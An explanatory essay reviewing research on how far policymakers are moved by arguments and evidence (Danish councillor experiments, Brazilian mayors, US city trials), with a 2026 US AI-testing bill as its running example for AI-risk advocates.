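# Do decision-makers rely on well-reasoned arguments? The evidence on policy influence and what it means for AI-risk advocates

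## What would it mean for a decision-maker to rely on an argument?

People who study policy influence ask why legislators, regulators, heads of government and company heads choose as they do, and how much the reasons and findings others present to them affect those choices. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) traces the field to the years when the US government began funding social science on a large scale and scholars wanted to know whether anyone used the results. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists have worked on the question since, but they still share no general theory of how governments make policy.

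The answer matters to people who warn of extreme AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so much of their case has to be argument about what more capable systems would do. Improving those arguments is worth a great deal of work if officials weigh them, but that work would be more useful elsewhere if officials mostly follow trusted people, headlines or organised interests.

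### The parts of a message

Take a bill that requires companies to run safety tests on their AI models and let outsiders check the results. US senators were negotiating something close to this in September 2026, and on 16 September a group of organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory, independent evaluations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it (ARI, 2026). The letter combines several things that usually reach decision-makers together.

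The letter contains an argument, meaning premises that someone offers as reasons for a conclusion. The premises are roughly that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure reveals only what the companies allow. The conclusion is that audits must be compulsory and independent. A reader can dispute each premise, and the argument stays the same whoever signs it. Evidence, by contrast, means research findings or data that someone offers in support of a claim. The letter contains little evidence. The signatories refer to the summer's AI incidents and to whistleblowers, but they give no figures.

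They also tell a short story in which companies betray the public again and again until Congress steps in. This is a narrative, a message with characters, a plot and a moral, which the teller uses to define a problem or its solution. The frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, is mostly public safety and national security. The same bill could be framed around economic competition or ethics without any change to its text. The list of names at the end provides a cue, a signal from a trusted person, party or group that a decision-maker follows instead of studying the matter. The list puts Consumer Reports and Public Citizen beside the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, so an aide who reads nothing else learns that groups which seldom agree want this bill.

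A senator relies on the argument only if its premises influence the senator's decision. Suppose the aide received a version with the reasoning garbled and the signatures intact. If the senator backs the bill just as firmly, the senator was relying on the signatures. That can be sensible, since following well-chosen people is often a good way to reach the right answer. The reasoning may still have influenced the senator indirectly, by convincing the organisations that signed.

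### From attention to implementation

"Influence" can mean an effect on whether an official pays attention to an issue, what they believe about it, what position they take publicly, whether they help adopt a policy, or how an agency implements that policy. The events of September 2026 show that these are only loosely connected.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) described alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. It also reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide after heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. The issue had high salience, which is how much attention the public, the media or officials give to something at a given time.

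A decision-maker can take a strong public position on AI without holding the belief that advocates of extreme-risk policy usually try to instil first. On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a law that would make companies liable for harm from recklessly designed AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he also said that he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. His reason was the ordinary one that whoever makes a dangerous product should pay for the damage.

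Politicians who take a position may still fail to turn it into law. Andrew Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders just to hold a vote on their AI bill. Reuters judged that the separate measure Senate negotiators were discussing was unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it, because President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

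A law on testing can still turn out to be strict or to demand little. The negotiators' draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". *Anthropic's Attempt to Intervene in AI Legislation*, a Mehr News article, draws on a Reuters report to describe another US bill, which requires companies to test their most advanced models and accept independent evaluators. The companies may pay those evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on what they find. Evaluators who find an immediate danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department can then ask a judge to halt the model but cannot halt it itself. How well this works would depend on who the evaluators are, what they may see and how quickly a court acts.

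Each gap has its own cause. Attention moves to other issues before anyone has studied the matter. An official may believe a warning but keep quiet because voters or party leaders disagree. Giving a speech is easy, but passing an American law takes majorities in two chambers and normally a president's signature. The agency that carries out the law needs staff and money, which the law may not provide. A study can therefore show that a message changed officials' beliefs without showing that it affected policy.

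### What officials do with research

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying what it means to "use" research, and most later studies borrow her vocabulary. Instrumental use means using research to make a decision. A senator's staff might read that models pass a certain test of dangerous capability and write that test into a bill. Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem. After years of hearing about systems that evade oversight, the same staff may come to see AI as a problem of containment as well as consumer protection. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision that has already been made.

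Scholars label the uses of research differently. Weiss's list, as the National Research Council gives it, includes "tactical" use, where people use research to support or attack a proposal, and "imposed" use, where a rule requires officials to consult evidence. Other scholars added "symbolic" use as a separate category, though many writers now also use that word for tactical use.

Weiss thought direct, instrumental use of research was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises the conditions she listed for it in 1979. It requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, reach the decision-makers while they are considering the issue, and not conflict with strong political interests. When research did have a direct effect, she wrote, it was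 usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". The National Research Council agreed, with exceptions such as the formula that turns census counts into seats in Congress. It also cited an estimate that programmes whose federal funding depended on proof of effectiveness made up less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011, about $1.2 billion out of $670 billion. That is a narrow measure, since research can also shape programmes whose funding doesn't depend on such proof.

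A technical clause in the testing bill, such as one specifying which test to run, might meet Weiss's conditions. The larger question of whether advanced AI could escape human control meets few of them, because experts dispute the findings and large companies have a stake in the answer. Officials seem more likely to use research on that question conceptually. Weiss argued in 1977 that they use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". But she warned that oversimplified and mistaken ideas enter government in the same way as sound ones, which she called "endarkenment".

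### Why people short of time use shortcuts

An official who weighed every argument in full would resemble the "economic man" of older economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines him as an agent with complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to compute which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in complex choices. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour for creatures with limited information and ability to calculate, an idea he later called bounded rationality.

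Simon gives the example of a man selling a house. Offers come one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Because he can't compare them all, he sets an acceptable price, $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried the same approach on two chess positions, where sixteen further moves allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for clearly winning positions and checking the replies to promising moves, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Searching until something is good enough and then stopping became known as satisficing. It is one of many heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace full examination of the reasons.

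Simon's paper proposes a model that he said drew on common experience. It reports no experiment, but it does explain why a conscientious person would use shortcuts. An aide with one afternoon to assess the AI testing bill may check that two experts she trusts support it and that no large local employer objects, then recommend voting for it. She wants to be right but is short of time. Motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to fit what one already believes or wants, is a different problem, and more time would not necessarily fix it.

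Paul Cairney applies the idea to government in *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016). Policymakers cannot consider all the relevant evidence, so they use "rational" shortcuts to gather enough of it and "irrational" ones that draw on emotion, belief and habit. According to HRB's *Inconvenient truths about evidence-informed policy*, he told a webinar that most policymakers do not read academic work and often look to trusted sources.

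Cairney also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of evidence, which more research can reduce, while ambiguity means that people understand the problem itself in different ways. More test results would reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but they would not settle whether the testing bill is about product liability, as Hawley presents it, a race with China, or human survival. Advocates who answer every doubt with another technical report treat ambiguity as uncertainty. AI risk is so new and technical that few officials can check the reasoning for themselves, so they probably rely on shortcuts at least as much as they do when making decisions about schools or taxes.

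### Three views of what decides

Scholars can hold that reasons and evidence matter without assuming that officials are perfectly rational. They can cite Weiss's account of how ideas seep in slowly. They can also cite the National Research Council's observation that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore, and it gains a larger place in the debate over time. By that reasoning, even symbolic use of evidence does some good. If these scholars are right, a stronger case for testing AI models should win more support over the years, including from people with no prior loyalty to its advocates.

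Others hold that policy decisions depend on attention and shortcuts. Officials can deal with only a few problems at once, and they often take up a problem because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to it. They then choose among solutions mostly by following cues they trust. Weiss herself wrote that policymaking bodies are unlikely to be receptive to research on a condition until it has become thoroughly political and people agree that it is a pressing problem. On this account, the testing bill would advance only in the weeks after an incident, and the quality of the reasoning behind it would make little difference to the timing.

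Another view is that interests decide policy, and that officials do what their voters, donors and organised supporters want and find the reasons afterwards. The political scientist Jeffrey Henig, quoted by the National Research Council, says that his discipline treats information "as sources of power first and foremost". On this view, we would expect a testing bill to pass only in a form that the strongest affected groups can accept. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill in the Mehr News report highlighted proposals the company had made earlier in the year. This is consistent with the influence of interests, but also with Anthropic having simply made good proposals, and the news report alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

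### How researchers measure influence

The cleanest way to separate an argument from its messenger is a survey experiment, which randomly varies what respondents read and compares their answers. A researcher could send the testing letter to several hundred legislative aides, half with the original reasons and half with weaker ones, over the same signatures. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear gap in the answers must come from the reasons. But the survey measures only stated opinions. An aide risks nothing by ticking a box, no party leader is watching, and the opinion may not last a week.

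A field experiment randomly varies a real contact or message and measures what people then do. Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran one with 96 offices of the 2019–2020 US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Trained staff asked each office in one group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers in that field. The control offices received publicly available research materials. About six months later, the offices with meetings rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues (p = 0.04). The groups did not differ in how they valued research for making decisions directly or for defending positions. Compared with the control group, 23.3% more of the offices with meetings introduced bills that included language about research.

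This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because bills are public acts. But the coders counted a bill as using research even if it only called for a new study, so a bill's wording does not prove that research findings shaped the policy. The trial also tracked bills only to introduction, not to enactment. Because the control offices had research materials too, the trial mostly varied personal contact and tailored help. It cannot show whether offices found the researchers' arguments convincing or just found the researchers useful. Child and family policy also has decades of studies behind it, and there is no dispute that children's welfare is a policy issue. An office working on extreme AI risk would have much less settled material to draw on.

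Other trials stop at a similar point. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) measured state legislators' use of research in public discourse. There is a practical reason for stopping there, since a legislature may pass only one major AI law in a decade and nobody can randomise that.

Case studies, which reconstruct a decision from documents, votes and interviews, can follow an issue through to implementation. They are good for establishing the order of events. For instance, the Senate talks were under way by 15 September 2026, so the letter of 16 September cannot have started them. Case studies are much less useful for working out what would have happened otherwise. A resignation, a fall in share prices and public pleas from company heads all came within days of each other, and even a historian with every document would struggle to judge how much influence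 each had. Researchers also tend to choose cases where something changed, which makes whatever preceded the change look influential.

Many researchers take the simpler approach of asking officials what persuaded them, but the answers may be unreliable. Long, Green and colleagues surveyed 80 congressional staff about their use of research in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, and described the tools for measuring it as still emerging. The National Research Council concluded that researchers have no access to what goes on in an official's mind, and that officials themselves probably cannot draw sharp distinctions when explaining how they used research. Officials also have a reason to say they studied the evidence even if they followed their party leader, because it sounds better.

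In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, one participant said it would be great "if our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists". This is more believable than a claim to have followed the evidence, because it doesn't flatter the speaker. But it doesn't show whether the lobbyists won with money, useful drafting or a good argument.

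## Do politicians change their minds when shown evidence?

Officials' accounts of what persuaded them are unreliable, so some researchers have given politicians information and recorded what they concluded from it. The results seem contradictory. Danish city councillors often misread a simple table when the right answer conflicted with their political views, while mayors and other local officials in Brazil moved their estimates towards the findings of academic studies.

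### Two schools in Denmark

In November 2014 researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 (39%) took part in a survey. Councils are responsible for schools, elderly care and other services, and they regularly decide whether to hand one to a private contractor. Councillors disagree about this on ideological grounds. The survey began with three questions about whether public or private suppliers should deliver public services, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

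Later, some of the councillors saw a table of parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. The table gave numbers of parents, so they had to work out the percentages. For example, if 84 of 100 parents are satisfied at one school and 150 of 200 at the other, the second has more satisfied parents, but the first does better, by 84% to 75%. The percentages in this example are from the experiment, but the counts are invented. The researchers told everyone that the table's data were fictitious.

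The researchers randomly varied the names, so some councillors compared "school A" with "school B" and others compared a public school with a private one. The researchers also swapped the numbers, so that the public school did better in some versions and the private school in others. Other councillors did the same exercise with road maintenance.

With neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors got the answer right, and their politics made no significant difference. With the labels "public" and "private", 84–98% of councillors got it right when the answer suited their views, compared with only 38–61% of those whose views it contradicted most. Because the labels were assigned at random and the sums were the same, a lack of skill with numbers can't explain the gap.

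Three of the four comparisons were statistically significant, and the fourth was in the same direction. A representative sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a broadly similar pattern, though their bias appeared only with schools. Politicians and citizens did not differ significantly, so the councillors' practice in reading reports apparently did little to protect them from bias.

This is usually interpreted as motivated reasoning, but there are other possible explanations. A councillor who has believed for twenty years that public schools are better may add the table to everything else she knows and answer from all of it. That would be a reasonable way to form an opinion about schools, although the question was only about the table. Others may have used the label as a shortcut to avoid the arithmetic. And since the schools were fictitious, councillors lost nothing by giving the answer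 that sounded loyal. They might read more carefully when a real contract depends on it.

### Why more evidence widened the gap

The researchers expected more evidence to overcome the bias. To test this, they asked all the councillors to compare a public and a private provider of rehabilitation. Some saw success figures for one type of injury, others for three or five. For every type, one provider succeeded in about 83% of cases and the other in about 75%, so the extra figures did not increase the better provider's lead.

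When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most in favour of private provision and those most opposed grew from 28 percentage points when they were shown one figure to 50 when they were shown five. Most of the growth came from those in favour, whose share of correct answers rose from about 77% to 92%, while the share among those opposed changed little.

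The researchers suggested three possible reasons but could not test which was right. First, five unwelcome figures are more uncomfortable than one, which may give people a stronger motive to explain them away. Second, people given too many numbers to take in may look only at those that fit their expectations, although this fits less well here because the same provider did better in every row. Third, more numbers may require more deliberate thought, which some earlier studies of the public have linked to stronger bias. A simpler possibility is that the extra rows could have reassured people who already found the answer plausible, while the others had stopped reading.

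This result is weaker than the one about labels. The widening was significant only when the private provider was better, and only in the comparison between one figure and five. This part of the survey also had no version with neutral names. The result gives reason to doubt that a longer report will persuade a sceptical legislator, but it doesn't show that evidence backfires.

### Having to give reasons

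Politicians constantly have to defend their judgements in debates and interviews. Studies have found that having to justify a judgement usually makes ordinary people more careful. Another Danish experiment tested whether the same is true of politicians. The researchers asked 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public to compare two suppliers of elderly care, with satisfaction rates of 83.0% and 74.7%. They warned some participants that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better.

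The table gives the estimated share of correct answers among people whose politics the right answer suited most and least.

| | Answer suits their politics | Answer goes against their politics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

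The requirement seems to have made the public less biased and politicians more biased. The change was statistically significant among politicians but fell just short of the usual standard among the public (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. Both Danish surveys went to every councillor in the country in late 2014. Many of the same people probably answered both, so the second survey is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

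In a separate test, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to reveal facts about two schools. Those who had to justify their answer spent an average of 29.3 seconds reading, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others, so a lack of effort does not explain why politicians became more biased. They seem to have used the extra effort to prepare a defence.

When the researchers divided the councillors by experience, they found the effect only among those who had been in office for at least five years, and not among those elected the year before. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and to turn to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are only suggestive. But they fit the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend positions, because voters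 punish them for changing their minds.

Advocates of AI regulation often want legislators to explain themselves in public. If the Danish result holds more widely, a hearing may be a poor place to change the mind of a senator who has already taken a position. A private conversation before the senator takes a position might work better, though the experiment did not test that.

### Brazilian officials and the value of a study

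Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Almost half were mayors, and the rest were mostly local legislators and heads of municipal departments. The study was about early childhood programmes, which aim to improve young children's cognitive skills.

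Each official first estimated how much such a programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered the result of a real trial, revealing only its location and the number of children in it. The officials had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and stated the most they would give up to see the result. The researchers then drew a number of tickets at random, and anyone who had offered at least that many gave up the number drawn and saw the result. Officials therefore could not gain by understating how much they valued the information.

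The average bid was about 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at roughly $36, and 99% of officials bid something. The researchers set the price at zero for 80–90% of officials so that they could see how those with little interest in research reacted, as well as the keen ones.

Officials who saw a result then gave a new estimate. The researchers described the change with a simple formula:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

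Here *w* is the weight the official puts on the study, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its result outright). The average was about one third. At that weight, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a trial that found 0.1 would then expect about 0.3. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain of about 0.2.

Officials varied a lot around the average. About 28% did not move, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's finding and 13% overshot it. Another 15% moved in the wrong direction. Officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, so someone who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would appear not to have moved. Rounding therefore probably explains some of the apparent lack of movement and some of the overshooting.

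Hjort and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. An official with this bias who starts out optimistic about a programme should react more to an even more optimistic study than to a disappointing one. The officials instead reacted slightly more to findings that went against their beliefs. They also did not react more to good news about the programme than to bad news, although the estimates were imprecise, particularly for the larger trials, and the study could have missed a modest bias.

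The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after participants read a result. Some officials may have changed their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to, although they answered privately on a tablet. The researchers recruited participants during conference breaks, and people interested in education may have been more willing to take part. The experiment is still good evidence that many elected officials will revise a factual estimate when someone gives them a clear finding. The same team ran a separate field experiment to see whether mayors went on to adopt a policy.

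### Do officials notice how good the evidence is?

The Brazilian officials gave somewhat more weight to stronger evidence. They bid about 9% more for trials with large samples and shifted their beliefs further towards the results of those trials. But they took much less account of sample size than a statistician would. The Colombian trial had 1,420 children, almost eleven times as many as the 130 in the Jamaican trial. In a simple statistical model, the weight officials gave the study relative to their earlier beliefs should also have been about eleven times greater for the Colombian trial, but it was only 1.8 times greater.

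*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) varied precision more directly. It surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers, and they were programme officers and mid-level government staff rather than politicians. The others were researchers or aid agency staff.

Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment. They then saw new results that were better or worse than they had expected. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range showing how precise an estimate is. The researchers chose its width at random, independently of whether the results were good or bad.

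Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while someone who followed the rules of probability would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a range of likely effects 31% narrower than that person's. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite being less familiar with the programmes. However, the finding about confidence intervals was not significant in every analysis, and participants took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead.

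Participants did respond to precision when allocating money. The researchers asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice. Those who saw wider intervals for cash transfers gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less on average and research 5.7 points more. People may therefore be more cautious when evidence is imprecise, even if they are poor at adjusting a numerical forecast for uncertainty. An AI-risk advocate who admits that an estimate is uncertain could lose some support for immediate action but gain some for research.

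### Are politicians any better at decisions than citizens?

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and concluded that they are at least as prone to standard errors of judgement as citizens, despite having advisers and a lot of practice. Two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that they interviewed several hundred politicians face to face and gave several thousand citizens the same questions.

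In one question, the researchers asked politicians and citizens whether to extend a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and recovered less than planned. The department running it wanted another $100 million. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports that 84% of the politicians would extend it, compared with 71% of citizens. The researchers saw this as the sunk cost fallacy, where people continue with something because they have already spent money on it.

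That interpretation is open to question. The department forecast that the extension would recover the missing money and pay back the extra $100 million, so anyone who believed the forecast had a good reason to vote yes. Politicians may trust such forecasts more than citizens do. If politicians supported the extension because of the money already lost, a bigger loss should also have increased their support. Instead, 86% supported it when the shortfall was $50 million and 81% when it was $200 million, a difference that was not significant.

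The evidence on framing is stronger. In a well-known problem, people choose between two responses to a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and one that is a gamble. Some people read about the results as lives saved, and others read about the same results as deaths. Among politicians, 41% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80% when they read about deaths. Among citizens, the shares were 36% and 71%. Politicians could therefore vote differently on the same AI risk depending on which of two accurate descriptions they read.

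Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more likely than citizens to prefer whichever policy the question presented as the status quo. At present, this tendency favours those who would let AI companies test their own models. If Congress passed a law requiring outside testing, the same tendency would help to protect that law.

### Why the results differ

The Danish and Brazilian results are more similar than they first appear, because both groups contained many people who followed the evidence and many who didn't. Even among the Danish councillors whose politics the answer contradicted most, roughly half got it right. More than 40% of the Brazilian officials either kept their existing beliefs or moved further from the evidence.

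The clearest remaining difference is what people had at stake. In Denmark, the label "private" linked the answer to one of the main divisions in local politics. In Brazil, officials' earlier beliefs were guesses about test scores, and a mayor could revise a guess from 0.4 to 0.3 without contradicting their party or an earlier speech. The test for confirmation bias in Brazil looked only at whether people defended these guesses, so it could not show whether they would have defended their ideology.

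Labels seem to matter more than the topic. Councillors showed the bias even on road maintenance, which is less politicised than schools, and it disappeared in both cases when the researchers removed the labels. Officials in the Brazilian study might have resisted the results more if the childhood programme had been linked to a particular party. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

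Incentives probably explain some of the difference too, but paying people to be accurate may not be the incentive that matters most. Hjort and colleagues randomly varied the rewards for accurate predictions and found that the size of the reward didn't affect people's beliefs. The justification experiment suggests that politicians care more about having a position they can defend, but the officials in Brazil answered in private and had nobody to argue with.

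The format of the information may matter too. Brazilian officials read a single calculated result, while Danish councillors had to work out percentages from a table, which left more room for them to rely on a hunch. The Brazilian officials may also have found the information more credible because a municipal association they trusted hosted the conferences.

Extreme AI risk resembles the Brazilian case in some ways. Many legislators have no settled view of it, and in September 2026 Republicans and Democrats were working together on AI bills. The weaker someone's existing belief, the more a new finding should move them. But if one party takes up AI safety and the other opposes it, politicians could read a report on dangerous capabilities the way they read the table about public and private schools. The report would also be easier to dismiss than the table was, because no calculation settles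 whether future systems will escape human control.

### Has anyone tested the arguments themselves?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an argument's quality. A study could do this by, for example, sending legislative aides the AI testing letter with either strong or weak reasons and the same signatures. Such studies of officials are hard to find, which is a serious gap because they are needed to establish whether officials rely on well-reasoned arguments.

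Vivalt and Coville come closest, since they varied the precision of the evidence independently of what it appeared to show. But precision is only one part of quality, and someone can still draw a bad conclusion from a very precise estimate. The difference between large and small trials in Brazil has the same limitation, and some officials said they preferred large trials because these were more likely to have tested a programme at scale or one run by a government.

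The Danish experiment comes closer to testing reasoning, because councillors had to infer from the figures in the tables which supplier was better. Many rejected that conclusion when they disliked it, although most made the same inference when the suppliers had neutral names. So a valid argument is not always enough to persuade a politician. But since every councillor received a valid argument, the experiment can't show whether a bad one would have been just as persuasive.

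Records of parliamentary debate are another possible source of evidence, but the quality of debate doesn't vary at random. Legislators may argue more carefully when they are already close to agreement, or when party leaders have left them free to decide. Those conditions could produce a link between good debate and a particular outcome even if the arguments changed nobody's mind.

A direct test looks feasible, because nearly a thousand Danish councillors answered an e-mailed survey. Agreeing on which arguments are good would be harder. Researchers could start with clear logical errors, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and see whether legislators or their aides notice. For AI risk, they would also need arguments that experts on different sides accept as fair versions of their own views. Otherwise the results would mostly reflect which side the researchers favour.

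## When evidence convinces officials, does policy follow?

An official can revise an estimate in a survey without acting on it. The researchers who measured Brazilian officials' beliefs about childhood programmes therefore ran a separate experiment on a different policy, and checked what municipalities were doing more than a year after their mayors had heard the research.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

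In late 2016 the National Confederation of Municipalities, an association of Brazilian local governments, held a convention for mayors who were about to start a term. Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 of these mayors and randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 were not invited but could attend all the association's regular training.

At the session, a Brazilian instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's impact and showed the mayors a template for a letter reminding people to pay their taxes. She then presented the results of trials of such letters. In one trial, in Peru, a simple reminder increased compliance by 10%, and a version that added that most people pay on time increased it by 20%. The mayors could ask questions for the last 15 minutes, and they took home a printed summary.

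Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of the officials who answered said their municipality sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

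They could not get that figure by comparing mayors who came with mayors who stayed away. Those who came were younger and more likely to have a degree, so they might have adopted the letters anyway. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came. Running the calculation backwards gives the effect of the invitation itself:

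effect of an invitation = effect of attending × increase in attendance

≈ 10.3 points × 0.38 ≈ 3.9 points

So for every 100 mayors they invited, about 38 came, and about four more municipalities sent reminders than would have without the invitations. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) lists an adoption rate of 36% for this experiment, which is consistent with these results if it describes the invited municipalities (31.7 + 3.9 = 35.6).

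The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But the researchers got almost the same estimate from tax officials (10.3 points) as from mayors (11.3), which makes it less likely that the mayors were only saying what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

Some evidence suggests that the research itself made a difference. The instructor had told the mayors that reminders raise compliance by about 12%. When interviewers later asked officials to guess the effect, the mayors' attendance had reduced the officials' errors by about a fifth. This was also true of tax staff, so someone had apparently passed the information on to them.

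Hjort and colleagues discuss several other explanations. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, although about a third of municipalities already used reminders. The session may also have made unpaid taxes seem more urgent. If so, we might expect mayors to have tried other remedies too, but the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time.

The researchers also accept that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked just as well. This possibility matters most for the question of whether officials rely on arguments. The mayors heard the findings at an event run by an association they trusted, and the invitation named Columbia and Harvard. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the endorsement, the researchers would have needed another group of mayors who received the same template from the same people without the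 trial results.

### Cities that tested their own letters

The Brazilian mayors had to decide whether results from other places would apply to them. Many US cities have run their own trials, so their officials did not have that doubt.

Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped cities test small changes to letters, emails and text messages. A city might send some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then count how many paid. DellaVigna and colleagues asked the departments involved in 73 of these trials, across 30 cities, whether they had used the new version since.

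The cities had unusually few obstacles to acting on the results. The changes cost little, staff had dealt with legal and political objections before the trial, and the people who would have to adopt a change had helped design it. Officials also remembered the findings. Years later, 14 of the 15 who mentioned a trial's results to the researchers recalled them correctly.

Even so, the cities adopted only 20 of the 73 changes. Before the researchers published this result, 118 people, more than half of them academic researchers, predicted how often cities would adopt different kinds of change.

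| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 32% | 27% (20 of 73) |
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| New communication | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to an existing communication | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters came close on the overall adoption rate but overestimated how much a trial's success would affect adoption. They expected cities to adopt successful changes about four times as often as unsuccessful ones, but the actual difference was only five percentage points. The size of the effect may have mattered a little more. Cities adopted 38% of the changes in the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% in the third with the smallest, though this difference could be due to chance.

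Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending something similar before the trial. A department that mails every business a tax notice each year can easily swap in better wording, but if it sent reminders for the first time as part of a trial, someone has to organise the next mailing from scratch. After 46 of the 52 trials of new communications, the city sent nothing at all, rather than a worse version.

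Evidence did seem to matter when cities were already sending a letter. Among existing communications, they adopted nine of the ten changes that had a significant benefit and five of the other eleven. Subtracting these from the totals in the table leaves the new communications, of which cities adopted one of the 23 with a significant benefit and five of the other 29. These numbers are small, but they suggest that officials used the results to choose the wording of a letter they were going to send anyway, not to decide whether to start sending one.

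### Why good results went unused

The researchers did not randomly choose which communications would be new, so the gap could have other causes. The cost of printing and mailing new letters does not seem to explain it, because the gap was just as wide for emails, texts and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Cities adopted five of the six changes to existing online messages and four of the 24 new messages.

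Better-run cities might also be more likely both to send regular letters and to act on research. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same gap appeared between trials within a single city. But a city's departments may still differ, and DellaVigna and colleagues could check this only roughly, by looking at the forms departments put online.

They conclude that the main cause is organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its staff, budget and timetable already provide for. They then asked city officials what would help cities adopt successful changes. Officials from 25 trials in which the city had ignored a good result gave the highest rating to having decision-makers treat the change as a priority, as did a group of 45 other city officials. Both groups rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

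Cities missed most of the possible improvement because of inertia. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that if cities had adopted every change with a positive effect, the outcomes they cared about, such as the share of people paying on time, would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The changes they did adopt improved those outcomes by about 0.9 points.

Some trials influenced cities less directly. After 22% of the trials, staff said they had used similar wording elsewhere or that the city had gone on to run its own trials. This was more common after trials with significant results, and it did not depend on whether the original letter was new. It resembles what Weiss called conceptual use. This finding is much less certain than the one about routines because the researchers relied on what staff happened to mention.

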